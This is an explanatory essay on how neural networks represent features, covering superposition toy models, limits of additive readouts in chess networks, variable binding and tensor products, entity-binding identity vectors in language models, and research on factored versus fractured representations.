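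For larger codes, the number of dimensions the layer needs depends on the type of readout. If at most $k$ features are present at once, a decoder that searches for a small set of features to explain the activation vector needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k$. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that a linear readout (a fixed set of weighted sums) needs nearly $k^2$ dimensions to be accurate to within a small error for every allowed combination. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors. For a given $k$, the number of features that fit can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions under either type of readout. Superposition can therefore work with a linear readout if the features are sparse enough and small errors are acceptable.

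### The toy models of 2022

Superposition began as an explanation for patterns researchers had seen in trained networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to earlier studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to examine completely to find out whether training would produce superposition.

Each input was a list $x$ of $n$ invented features. A feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct it:

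$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU is the usual name for rectification. Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and the same vector reads the feature out again. Training minimised the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on features that the experimenters had marked as important. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU. For a single feature, the reconstruction is

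$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference, the amount that other features add to the readout of feature $i$ because their directions overlap with $w_i$. When feature $i$ is absent, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias $b_i$ lets it remove small positive interference too. The bias also lowers the readout when the feature is present, so the network has to lengthen $w_i$ to compensate.

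Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the three readouts before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. But if all three features have a value of 1, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

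One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear network always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when the features were always present. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by placing less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The most important features were the last to share a dimension.

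Elhage and colleagues also tried 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network stored exactly two features per dimension, again as opposite pairs. At other sparsity levels, it arranged them in triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. In the smallest networks, with two features and one dimension, the best solution switched abruptly between arrangements as sparsity or importance changed.

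How often features occur together affects which of them overlap. The networks tended to represent features that occurred together at right angles to each other if there was room, and features that excluded each other in opposite directions. A chess move can go in only one of its eight possible directions, so by this reasoning the features for these move directions should be able to overlap with little interference.

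Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of these results. The Redwood group also found that the conditions for superposition change considerably with the non-linear function. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in larger networks but were much less sure that the neat geometric shapes would, because they thought the shapes might be partly specific to the toy models.

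### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 account treats interference mainly as noise that a network must keep small or filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that interference can also be useful. They trained the same kind of network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. Related words formed clusters, and the months lay in a circle, as they do in some language models.

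The clusters were clear in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800. They reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. To filter out interference, a network needs a direction of about unit length for each stored feature, so its squared weights sum to roughly the number of features. If it relies on correlations between features instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours relying on correlations.

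A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The compass directions also form a cycle, so a chess network could plausibly arrange them in a circle if neighbouring directions tend to matter in the same positions.

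Evidence from full-sized language models is less direct. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a toy model to predict that a network's error should fall in proportion to $1/m$ if it uses superposition heavily. They based this on the average squared overlap between directions, which is also about $1/m$ if the directions are evenly spread. In openly available language models, the error fell roughly as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the prediction. However, the analysis treats every token as a feature and examines overlap only in the output layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match does not establish what causes the errors.

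Researchers have tested the effects of interference by attacking small networks. An attacker can change many features slightly at once, choosing the changes so that the features' overlaps all push one readout the same way. In the 2022 toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition appeared. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) in which the directions in a small classifier moved to right angles once it had as many dimensions as classes. None of 1,000 attacks on that classifier succeeded.

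It is less clear whether networks readily learn to compute with features in superposition, rather than only store them. Shi and colleagues review three studies of this question. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 sparse inputs. It had a lower error than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which mixed a little of the other inputs into each target output. The advantage disappeared without the mixing, although they reported only single runs.

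Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the measure of error. A network trained to minimise squared error handled half the inputs and dropped the rest. One trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, handled all 100. Each feature used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair they tested, moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the second feature's output the strongest, but the outputs averaged only about 81 per cent of the correct values.

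## What adding vectors can and cannot express

A neuron that reads a compositional code cannot select certain sets of moves. The same limit applies to move scores if each readout vector is a sum of parts, such as a direction and a distance. If a position is stored as a sum of piece vectors and square vectors, the sum does not record which piece stands on which square.

### Readout vectors built from a direction and a distance

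The 56 queen-style readout vectors in AlphaZero's policy head can take any values. Suppose that training made each of them the sum of a part for its compass direction, $u_d$, and a part for its distance, $v_r$:

$$w(d, r) = u_d + v_r$$

Leaving out the biases, the score of a move from a square with activation vector $h$ is then $z(d, r) = u_d \cdot h + v_r \cdot h$. Adding the scores for "three north" and "one east" gives

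$$z(\text{north}, 3) + z(\text{east}, 1) = u_{\text{north}} \cdot h + v_3 \cdot h + u_{\text{east}} \cdot h + v_1 \cdot h = z(\text{north}, 1) + z(\text{east}, 3)$$

Together, the scores for "one north" and "three east" contain the same four dot products as the scores for "three north" and "one east", so the two totals are equal whatever $h$ is. No activation vector can make "three north" and "one east" each score higher than both of the other moves, because their total would then be higher too. A separate bias for each move would change the difference between the totals, but only by the same amount in every position.

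A good player often needs such a preference. In an invented position, White has a rook on d4 and a king on a1, and Black has a bishop on d7, a pawn on c6 and a king on h8. The rook can move three squares north to capture the undefended bishop, or one square east to a safe square. If it moves one square north, the pawn can take it, and if it moves three squares east, the bishop can take it. With additive readout vectors, at least one of these blunders must score at least as high as one of the sound moves.

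The softmax turns sums into products, so the probabilities of these four moves satisfy

$$p(\text{north}, 3)\; p(\text{east}, 1) = p(\text{north}, 1)\; p(\text{east}, 3)$$

In effect, the network's choices of direction and distance are independent. Suppose the search gives "three north" and "one east" 45 per cent each, and "one north" and "three east" 5 per cent each. North and east then total 50 per cent each, as do the two distances. The additive scores that best match the search, measured by the cross-entropy used in training, therefore give every move 25 per cent.

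A similar limit applies to knights if each jump's readout vector is a shared vector plus or minus a part for each of the three two-way choices. Reversing all three choices turns "two north, one east" into "one south, two west". The scores of the two jumps add up to the same total for every such pair, so the network cannot score both jumps in one pair higher than both jumps in another.

Free readout vectors avoid the limit because they do not have to be exact sums. An analyst can split any 56 vectors into

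$$w(d, r) = u_d + v_r + m_{d,r}$$

where the interaction $m_{d,r}$ is whatever the direction and distance parts leave over. The total for "three north" and "one east" can then differ from the total for the other two moves by

$$(m_{\text{north},3} + m_{\text{east},1} - m_{\text{north},1} - m_{\text{east},3}) \cdot h$$

The earlier layers have to produce activations that these interactions can use, which their non-linear steps make possible. Let $a$ be 1 if the nearest piece to the north is an undefended enemy, let $b$ be 1 if that piece is three squares away, and let each be 0 otherwise. A unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is active only when both conditions hold. The readout vector for "three north" can give this unit a weight that no other move's readout vector gives it.

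Non-linear layers do not help if the final readout vectors are strictly additive, because the proof holds for every $h$. Applying a softmax or a single ReLU to the final scores does not help either, because neither can reverse the order of two scores.

The source–destination head in later versions of Lc0 has no built-in limit of this kind, because its keys come from non-linear layers. But if each key were the sum of a file vector and a rank vector, the head could not favour both a3 and b4 over both a4 and b3 for the same piece. The coordinate code invented earlier to show how this head could pick out a knight's jump has this limit, so it can favour a single destination but not two opposite corners of a rectangle over the other two.

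### Which piece stands on which square

Now suppose a network has one vector for each type of piece and one for each square, and stores a position by adding up all the vectors that apply. A queen on d1 and a knight on g1 give

$$x_{\text{queen}} + x_{\text{d1}} + x_{\text{knight}} + x_{\text{g1}}$$

If the vectors for pieces and squares are simply added, a knight on d1 and a queen on g1 give the same sum as a queen on d1 and a knight on g1. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck and a capybara, whose added vectors can represent a scene that contains both animals, but not which of them is perched on the other. The missing step is binding, or recording which property belongs to which object.

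Later layers cannot recover the lost information. The two positions here have identical activations, so every later layer computes identical results for both. In the rook example, by contrast, the activations could still contain the necessary information, and a non-linear step could combine it. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ ways to rearrange the 32 pieces of the starting position on the squares they occupy. Nearly all of these arrangements are illegal, and they all have the same sum.

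### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection and tensor products

This weakness is related to an old dispute about whether neural networks can explain thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionists, like classical theorists, believe in mental representations, but objected that only classical theories give these representations a combinatorial structure like that of a sentence. The philosophical paper *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that, in such a structure, a complex symbol must have other symbols as literal parts, and its meaning must depend on what the parts mean and how they fit together.

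Anyone who can understand "the queen attacks the knight" can also understand "the knight attacks the queen". A classical theory explains this easily, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A plain sum of features has no arrangement, so it is the same for both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network might describe how a brain implements a classical symbol system, but could not replace the classical theory.

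Smolensky, a connectionist, replied that they were wrong about constituent structure because they had not appreciated what distributed representations could do. His alternative to a plain sum was the tensor product representation, which Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced and *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) develops at length. It describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. On a chessboard, the squares can be the roles and the pieces the fillers. To bind a piece to a square, the network multiplies every number in the square's vector $s$ by every number in the piece's vector $p$. The result is a table called the outer product. The network then adds up the tables for all the pieces:

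$$B = \sum_i s_i\, p_i^{\top}$$

In a two-square example, let d1 be (1, 0) and g1 be (0, 1), and let the queen be (1, 0) and the knight (0, 1). "Queen on d1, knight on g1" and "knight on d1, queen on g1" become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A table's rows stand for squares and its columns for pieces. Multiplying the table by the vector for d1 gives its first row, which is the vector for the piece on d1.

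A table of 64 squares by 12 types of piece needs 64 × 12 = 768 numbers to represent a whole board, whereas a plain sum needs only 64 + 12 = 76. If every square and every type of piece has its own unit, the table is the standard input of a chess network and contains the same 768 numbers as AlphaZero's 12 grids for the pieces in the current position. Smolensky treats such local codes as special cases of the tensor product.

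The square vectors can also be distributed, with fewer than 64 entries. They then overlap, so looking up d1 returns the piece there plus a fraction of other pieces:

$$B^{\top} s_{\text{d1}} = p_{\text{d1}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{d1}} (s_j \cdot s_{\text{d1}})\, p_j$$

The sum on the right is interference, as in superposition. It grows gradually as the board fills up, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation.

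Tensor products of large vectors have many entries. Binding two activation vectors with 256 entries each takes 65,536 numbers, and binding the result to a third takes nearly 17 million. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later research on such codes as a collection of tricks for avoiding this growth in size. One trick compresses the table back to the length of the original vectors, but the parts can then be recovered only approximately.

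In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that his solution did not work. The dispute depends on what counts as a part. A written sentence contains each of its words, but the queen's vector appears nowhere in a table built from overlapping vectors and has to be recovered by calculation. Smolensky wanted connectionists to develop new formal accounts of basic computational concepts rather than mainly study how networks implement classical symbols.

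### Separate tokens and separate subspaces

A chess transformer can avoid most of the binding problem by giving every square its own token. Monroe and colleagues represent a position as 64 vectors of 12 numbers. Each vector has a 1 for the piece on its square, or only zeros if the square is empty. The total is again 768 numbers, but the network does not have to bind pieces to squares because each vector already belongs to one. They say that each token can also specialise in its own square instead of representing the whole board, which greatly reduces the load on the network's parameters. However, every layer has to process 64 activation vectors, and each attention head has to compare 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares.

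Binding becomes a problem again when information moves between squares. To score a rook's moves from d1, the network may need to represent that an enemy queen stands to the north and an enemy knight to the east. If it adds vectors for "queen", "knight", "north" and "east" to the activations on d1, the sum does not show which piece is in which direction.

The network can solve this by giving each role its own subspace. Wattenberg and Viégas write the general form as

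$$r = Ax + By$$

Here the matrix $A$ transforms the vector for whatever is to the north, and $B$ transforms the vector for whatever is to the east, before the network adds them. If $A$ and $B$ write to different dimensions, the sum preserves which piece is in which direction. Eight directions and 12 types of piece would take 8 × 12 = 96 dimensions. Using the 64 squares as roles instead of the directions would take 64 × 12 = 768, as with the tensor product.

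Roles can also share dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, applying a different random rotation for each role sends the vector for "queen" to two nearly perpendicular directions. The network can then read both roles with small errors, which grow with the number of roles. Attention heads could produce such codes, because each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the parallel with random rotations is inexact. A head's output matrix reaches only part of the residual stream, the network contains non-linear steps, and nothing guarantees that the matrices of two heads are nearly perpendicular.

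### Identity vectors in language models

Language models have to bind things they have never seen together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where one of them lived. They found that the models add one matching pair of identity vectors, which work like tags, to the activations for Alice and France, and a different matching pair to those for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

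To test this, they used 500 examples to estimate the difference between the tags. They then swapped the tags on the countries, the people or both in LLaMA-30b, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
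|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the pairings, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. In another test, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for one country with those for a country from a different text. The model then linked the first person to the new country and did not change the other pair. Much of what constituents are supposed to allow is this kind of replacement, where changing one part changes the whole predictably, and the activations allow it whether or not a vector literally contains its parts.

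Adding tags to the activations preserves the pairing because the four words keep separate tokens. If the model added all four activation vectors together, the total would be the same for either pairing. The model therefore needs a way to compare tokens, and Feng and Steinhardt speculate that particular attention heads do this. The tags must also be far enough apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance with two people.

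The same tags often work across tasks. With three people and three countries, tags taken from a task about fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent for chance. Tags from a task whose answers were several tokens long gave 47 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

### Longer texts and binding errors

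Later research shows that the position of a pair in the text matters more than the short examples suggested. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They copied the activation vector at the last token from one text into another, choosing the texts so that three possible mechanisms would give different answers. A positional mechanism finds a group by its place in the list, such as "the second clause". A lexical mechanism finds the group containing the word in the question. A reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer word.

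With 20 groups in the text, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it became imprecise and explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour of a small Gemma model, which relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a model from all three mechanisms, and it reproduced the networks' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

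Texts can also give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B arrange these facts in a grid. At the token for a city, one direction in the activations encodes which person the city belongs to, in order of appearance, and another encodes which relation. When Dai and colleagues moved a city's activation vector across the plane formed by these two directions, the city's logit was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the cell's centre. Disturbing activations in this plane reduced accuracy much more than disturbing them along random directions. Adding a row vector and a column vector is enough here because each token has to record only one cell.

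A model can store a binding and still answer wrongly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested 16 openly available models on lists of eight pairs followed by random text. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still found the right answer in its activations about 32 per cent of the time, averaged across the 14 models with enough errors to measure. Guessing among the eight would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

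In a related task with six pairs, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. It also made between 3 and 36 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong. In a replication on four other small models, even pushing towards the known correct answer fixed at most 38 per cent of the errors. The task is artificial, and Ravulapalli and colleagues do not claim that the method works elsewhere.

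The type of network may matter less than its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a task with two pairs and a question, then tried to reverse their answers by exchanging estimated tags. The exchange worked every time in both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no attention, although Li and Webb do not know how the perceptron implements the mechanism. The success rate fell to 44 per cent when each word was always an entity or always an attribute in training, and to 23 per cent when the vocabulary had only five words.

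### How binding complicates the search for features

Researchers often look for features with dictionary learning, which tries to find a set of directions such that each activation vector is the sum of a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas explain why binding could make the results misleading. Suppose a network stores what stands to the north and to the east of a square as $Ax + By$. Dictionary learning would find one direction for "queen to the north" and another for "queen to the east". The two may be almost perpendicular, so a researcher could not tell from the directions that both involve a queen. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

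With tensor products, a researcher might find up to 768 directions for combinations of piece and square, instead of 12 for pieces and 64 for squares, and miss combinations that are too rare in the data. An earlier study found something similar in a language model, which had separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. Identity vectors may be even harder to find because they have no meaning of their own. They can differ from one text to the next, as long as those within each text are far enough apart.

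Duplicates can also make the best direction for predicting a network's behaviour different from the best one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the previous one, so that $t'_i = t_i + At_{i-1}$, and toxic content has the direction $v$ in the original tokens. A probe could detect toxic text using $Av$ alone, but removing $Av$ might have little effect on the next word if the network relies mainly on $v$. Wattenberg and Viégas present these arguments as conjectures based on idealised cases.

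A method for factoring combined features could help, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tried one on the Othello network in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. In this network, a single activation vector of 512 numbers has to hold the whole board. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of a square with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Building each direction by adding a vector for the square to one for its contents would not work, because the square's vector would raise all three scores equally and the probe would give the same answer for every square.

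Their probe instead learns a map from the activation vector to a table $B$, and scores each combination by multiplying the table by a vector $r_s$ for the square and a vector $f_c$ for its contents:

$$z_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each type of content, this probe was 99 per cent accurate and had 57.5 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85 per cent accuracy. When Lee and colleagues used the table to change what the network stored about one or more squares, the network's predicted moves matched the altered board with almost no errors. The vectors for the squares also reflected the board's geometry. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board.

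Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes tensor products. Researchers using the method must know in advance which parts to look for, such as squares and colours.

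## Why training produces separate directions

Training can produce a separate direction for each piece, square or type of move, even though no term in AlphaZero's training objective requires it. This is partly because the data already contain the separation. In chess, the separation is visible in a list of the moves each piece can make.

### Pieces as lists of moves

A chessboard has 4,096 pairs of a starting square and a destination. Each piece has a list with a 1 for every pair it can play on an empty board and a 0 for the rest. A rook has 14 moves from any square, so its list contains 64 × 14 = 896 ones. The bishop's list has 560, the king's 420 (without castling) and the knight's 336. A queen moves like a rook or a bishop, and no move belongs to both, so its list is the sum of theirs, with 896 + 560 = 1,456 ones.

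These lists are vectors, and the dot product of two of them is the number of moves they share.

| Pair | Moves in common | Angle between the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Queen and rook | 896 | 38° |
| Queen and bishop | 560 | 52° |
| Queen and king | 420 | 58° |
| King and bishop | 196 | 66° |
| King and rook | 224 | 69° |
| Rook and bishop | 0 | 90° |
| Knight and any of the others | 0 | 90° |

The knight's list is orthogonal to all the others, including the queen's, before any learning takes place. The queen's list is the sum of the rook's and the bishop's, so the five lists span only four dimensions.

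AlphaZero's input has a separate grid for each type of piece, so the queen's direction in the input is at right angles to both the rook's and the knight's. If the trained network represents queens and rooks as similar, the similarity must come from training.

In real games, pieces make some of their possible moves far more often than others. Kapicioglu, Iqbal and colleagues (2020), in *Chess2vec*, looked for structure in the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They had it play itself 23,096 times and kept the 881,779 moves that White made in games it won. They then counted how often each of White's 16 pieces made each of the 4,096 moves, which gave a 16 × 4,096 table. They converted each row to proportions, standardised each column and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a table.

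Five directions explained 81.0 per cent of the variance. Five is a natural choice because, if all pieces of a type had identical rows, the six different rows would span at most five dimensions after subtracting the average. Pieces of the same type had similar coordinates, although the table did not record their types. The exception was the bishops, which the third direction separated into the one on the dark squares and the one on the light squares. Each has 280 moves on an empty board and they share none, so their move lists are orthogonal, like those of the queen and the knight.

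*Chess2vec* analyses a table of move counts, not the activations of a network. Standardising the table's columns gives a rare move as much weight as a common one. Kapicioglu and colleagues also let a piece's vector vary with the position, by giving each piece a separate row for each of 32,768 random groups of positions. This version predicted 8.8 per cent of Stockfish's moves in a held-out test set. The types of piece are easy to recover from the moves alone, but this does not explain why gradient descent would separate them inside a network.

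### Predicting a world made of parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the information a network needs to predict the next token. Suppose a machine has three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every symbol. The probabilities sum to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions.

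If several machines run at once, a network can store its belief about them in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of states. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each machine in its own subspace. If machine $n$ has $d_n$ states, the number of dimensions is

$$\text{joint: } d_1 d_2 \cdots d_N - 1 \qquad \text{factored: } (d_1 - 1) + (d_2 - 1) + \dots + (d_N - 1)$$

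The factored form is smaller but can lose information. Suppose two switches are on with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. If they are independent, the probability is 0.42 that both are on, 0.28 that only the first is, 0.18 that only the second is and 0.12 that neither is. All four can be recalculated from 0.7 and 0.6. If the switches are not independent, the four probabilities could instead be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and each switch would still be on with the same probability as before. A network that stores only 0.7 and 0.6 cannot distinguish the two cases.

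The factored form loses nothing if the machines are conditionally independent, which means that each observed token updates the belief about each machine separately. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the beliefs about two machines, and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the matrices that update them after a particular token. Leaving out the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the joint belief changes according to

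$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)(T_1 \otimes T_2) = (\eta_1 T_1) \otimes (\eta_2 T_2)$$

Here $\otimes$ is the tensor product. A joint belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs therefore remains a product. The machines may still influence each other. For example, the second machine's behavior may depend on the symbol the first has just emitted, as long as the token reveals that symbol.

Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis is that transformers tend to learn the factored form even when they have room for the joint one, and even when factoring makes their predictions worse.

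### Five hidden machines

Researchers tested the hypothesis by training transformers on the combined output of five machines. Three machines had three hidden states each and emitted one of three symbols at each step. The other two emitted one of four symbols. Tracking each of these two also took three numbers, but no machine with a finite set of ordinary hidden states can reproduce their output. Each combination of the five symbols was a single token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. The transformers saw only arbitrary token numbers, so they had to infer from the sequences that there were five machines.

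The main transformer had four layers and activation vectors of 120 numbers. The joint form would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and the factored form in 5 × 2 = 10. Activations vary more along some dimensions than others, so Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. By that measure, the joint form needs 135 dimensions and the factored form 10. The trained network used 11, down from about 100 at the start of training. Linear readouts of its activations recovered the belief about each machine.

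A transformer with 480 numbers per vector learned the factored form even though it had room for the joint form. Lack of space could still explain the result for the network with 120 numbers per vector, which is too few for the joint form. The separation also appeared in the token vectors, before any attention layer. These vectors had about 12 substantial dimensions, the number needed for five separate codes for the emitted symbols, with two dimensions for each three-symbol machine and three for each four-symbol machine.

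The subspaces were nearly orthogonal. When Shai and colleagues varied one machine at a time, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the combined activations occupied 12. Counting dimensions does not show that subspaces are orthogonal, since two vectors 82 degrees apart also span two dimensions, so Shai and colleagues also measured overlap directly. The overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of machines, but only in the two strongest dimensions of each subspace.

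Within a subspace, beliefs that lead to similar predictions lie close together, so the theory does not predict right angles there. This overlap is useful because it reflects the similarity between beliefs, unlike the interference in the 2022 toy models of superposition.

In a second experiment, the five machines formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbol emitted by the one before it. The machines were therefore only conditionally independent, but the network again used 10 dimensions.

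In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues broke conditional independence by replacing up to half of all tokens with random ones. If a token matches the network's prediction for the first machine, it is more likely to be genuine, so it is also better evidence about the second machine. Beliefs about the two machines therefore become correlated, and the factored form discards that correlation. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed near 10 dimensions, but with more noise they slowly expanded as the network learned to use the correlations.

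Shai and colleagues interpret this early phase as a built-in preference for factoring. The evidence is suggestive, but we can't tell a factored code from another small code by counting dimensions. Even without noise, the activations shrank below 10 dimensions early in training before settling at 11, so part of the effect may arise because networks first learn a few simple patterns.

Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, matched the prediction only partly. A small one with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units used about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, also spread their activations across more dimensions. A recurrent network with 256 units had enough for the joint form but still came much closer to the factored form.

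### How far this applies to chess

The theory applies easily to tracking the board. Anyone who has read the full record of a game knows what stands on every square. Even if the squares depend strongly on each other across games, a belief held with certainty always factors, because a joint probability of 1 is a product of ones. Each square is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, counting color, so the factored form takes 64 × 12 = 768 dimensions. The joint form would take $13^{64} - 1$, or about $2 \times 10^{71}$, which no network could hold. AlphaZero's input already uses the factored form.

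Choosing a move is harder to factor, because the value of one move depends on many other pieces and on the alternatives. Separate beliefs about the best direction and the best distance for a queen-style move would take 7 + 6 = 13 dimensions, and a joint belief would take 55. In the earlier position with a rook on d4, the factored form would replace the search's probabilities of 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent with 25 per cent for every move, as additive scores would. Shai and colleagues measure this kind of loss with the relative entropy

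$$C = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the actual probability of a combination and $q_i$ is the product of its separate totals. For the rook, $C$ is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two two-way choices.

If chess networks behave like the transformers in the noise experiment, they should first learn which directions and distances tend to be good, and later add dimensions for particular combinations. This is a guess, because the random tokens in the experiment only slightly complicated an otherwise separable world, whereas good chess moves depend on combinations almost everywhere.

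Storing beliefs separately is also different from calculating them separately. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes a task in which evidence about several hidden variables accumulates over time. After one observation, the beliefs of every network and idealised predictor looked separate. By the last observation, they became entangled in a naive Bayes predictor, which treats the variables as independent, and in a recurrent network that had learned only its input and output weights. They stayed separate in a fully trained recurrent network and in the ideal predictor, which calculates with the joint distribution. A chess network might likewise need to account for how pieces interact in order to keep accurate, separate information about each one.

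### The case that training fractures representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training often produces fractured and entangled representations instead of neatly separated ones. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. A chess network would be fractured if it recognised attacks along a file in one way for rooks and in another for queens. It would be entangled if adjusting the rook version also changed how the network valued castling. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart.

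Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network drew each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. One of the pictures was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a layered version of the network that drew it, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The new picture was effectively identical to the original.

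These networks take only pixel coordinates as input, so a researcher can also draw the response of any hidden neuron as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers. The trained network showed a patchwork of irregular patterns and became symmetrical only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Single-weight changes in the trained network distorted the picture with no clear meaning.

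The trained network might have been orderly along directions other than its individual neurons, as with the rotated codes described earlier. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining the principal components of the activations and by moving the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, and the disorder persisted in networks that used only ReLU units.

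The evidence from larger models is weaker. The 2020 language model GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have unified its methods of adding or might just have covered more cases, and we cannot tell which from its answers. They also cite an analysis of an Othello network that had learned many local rules, such as one for updating three particular squares after a disc on A4, instead of a general rule for flipping discs. Yet linear probes can read the state of the board from Othello networks very accurately. A network can therefore represent the board along directions that linear probes can read and still use many local rules to update that representation.

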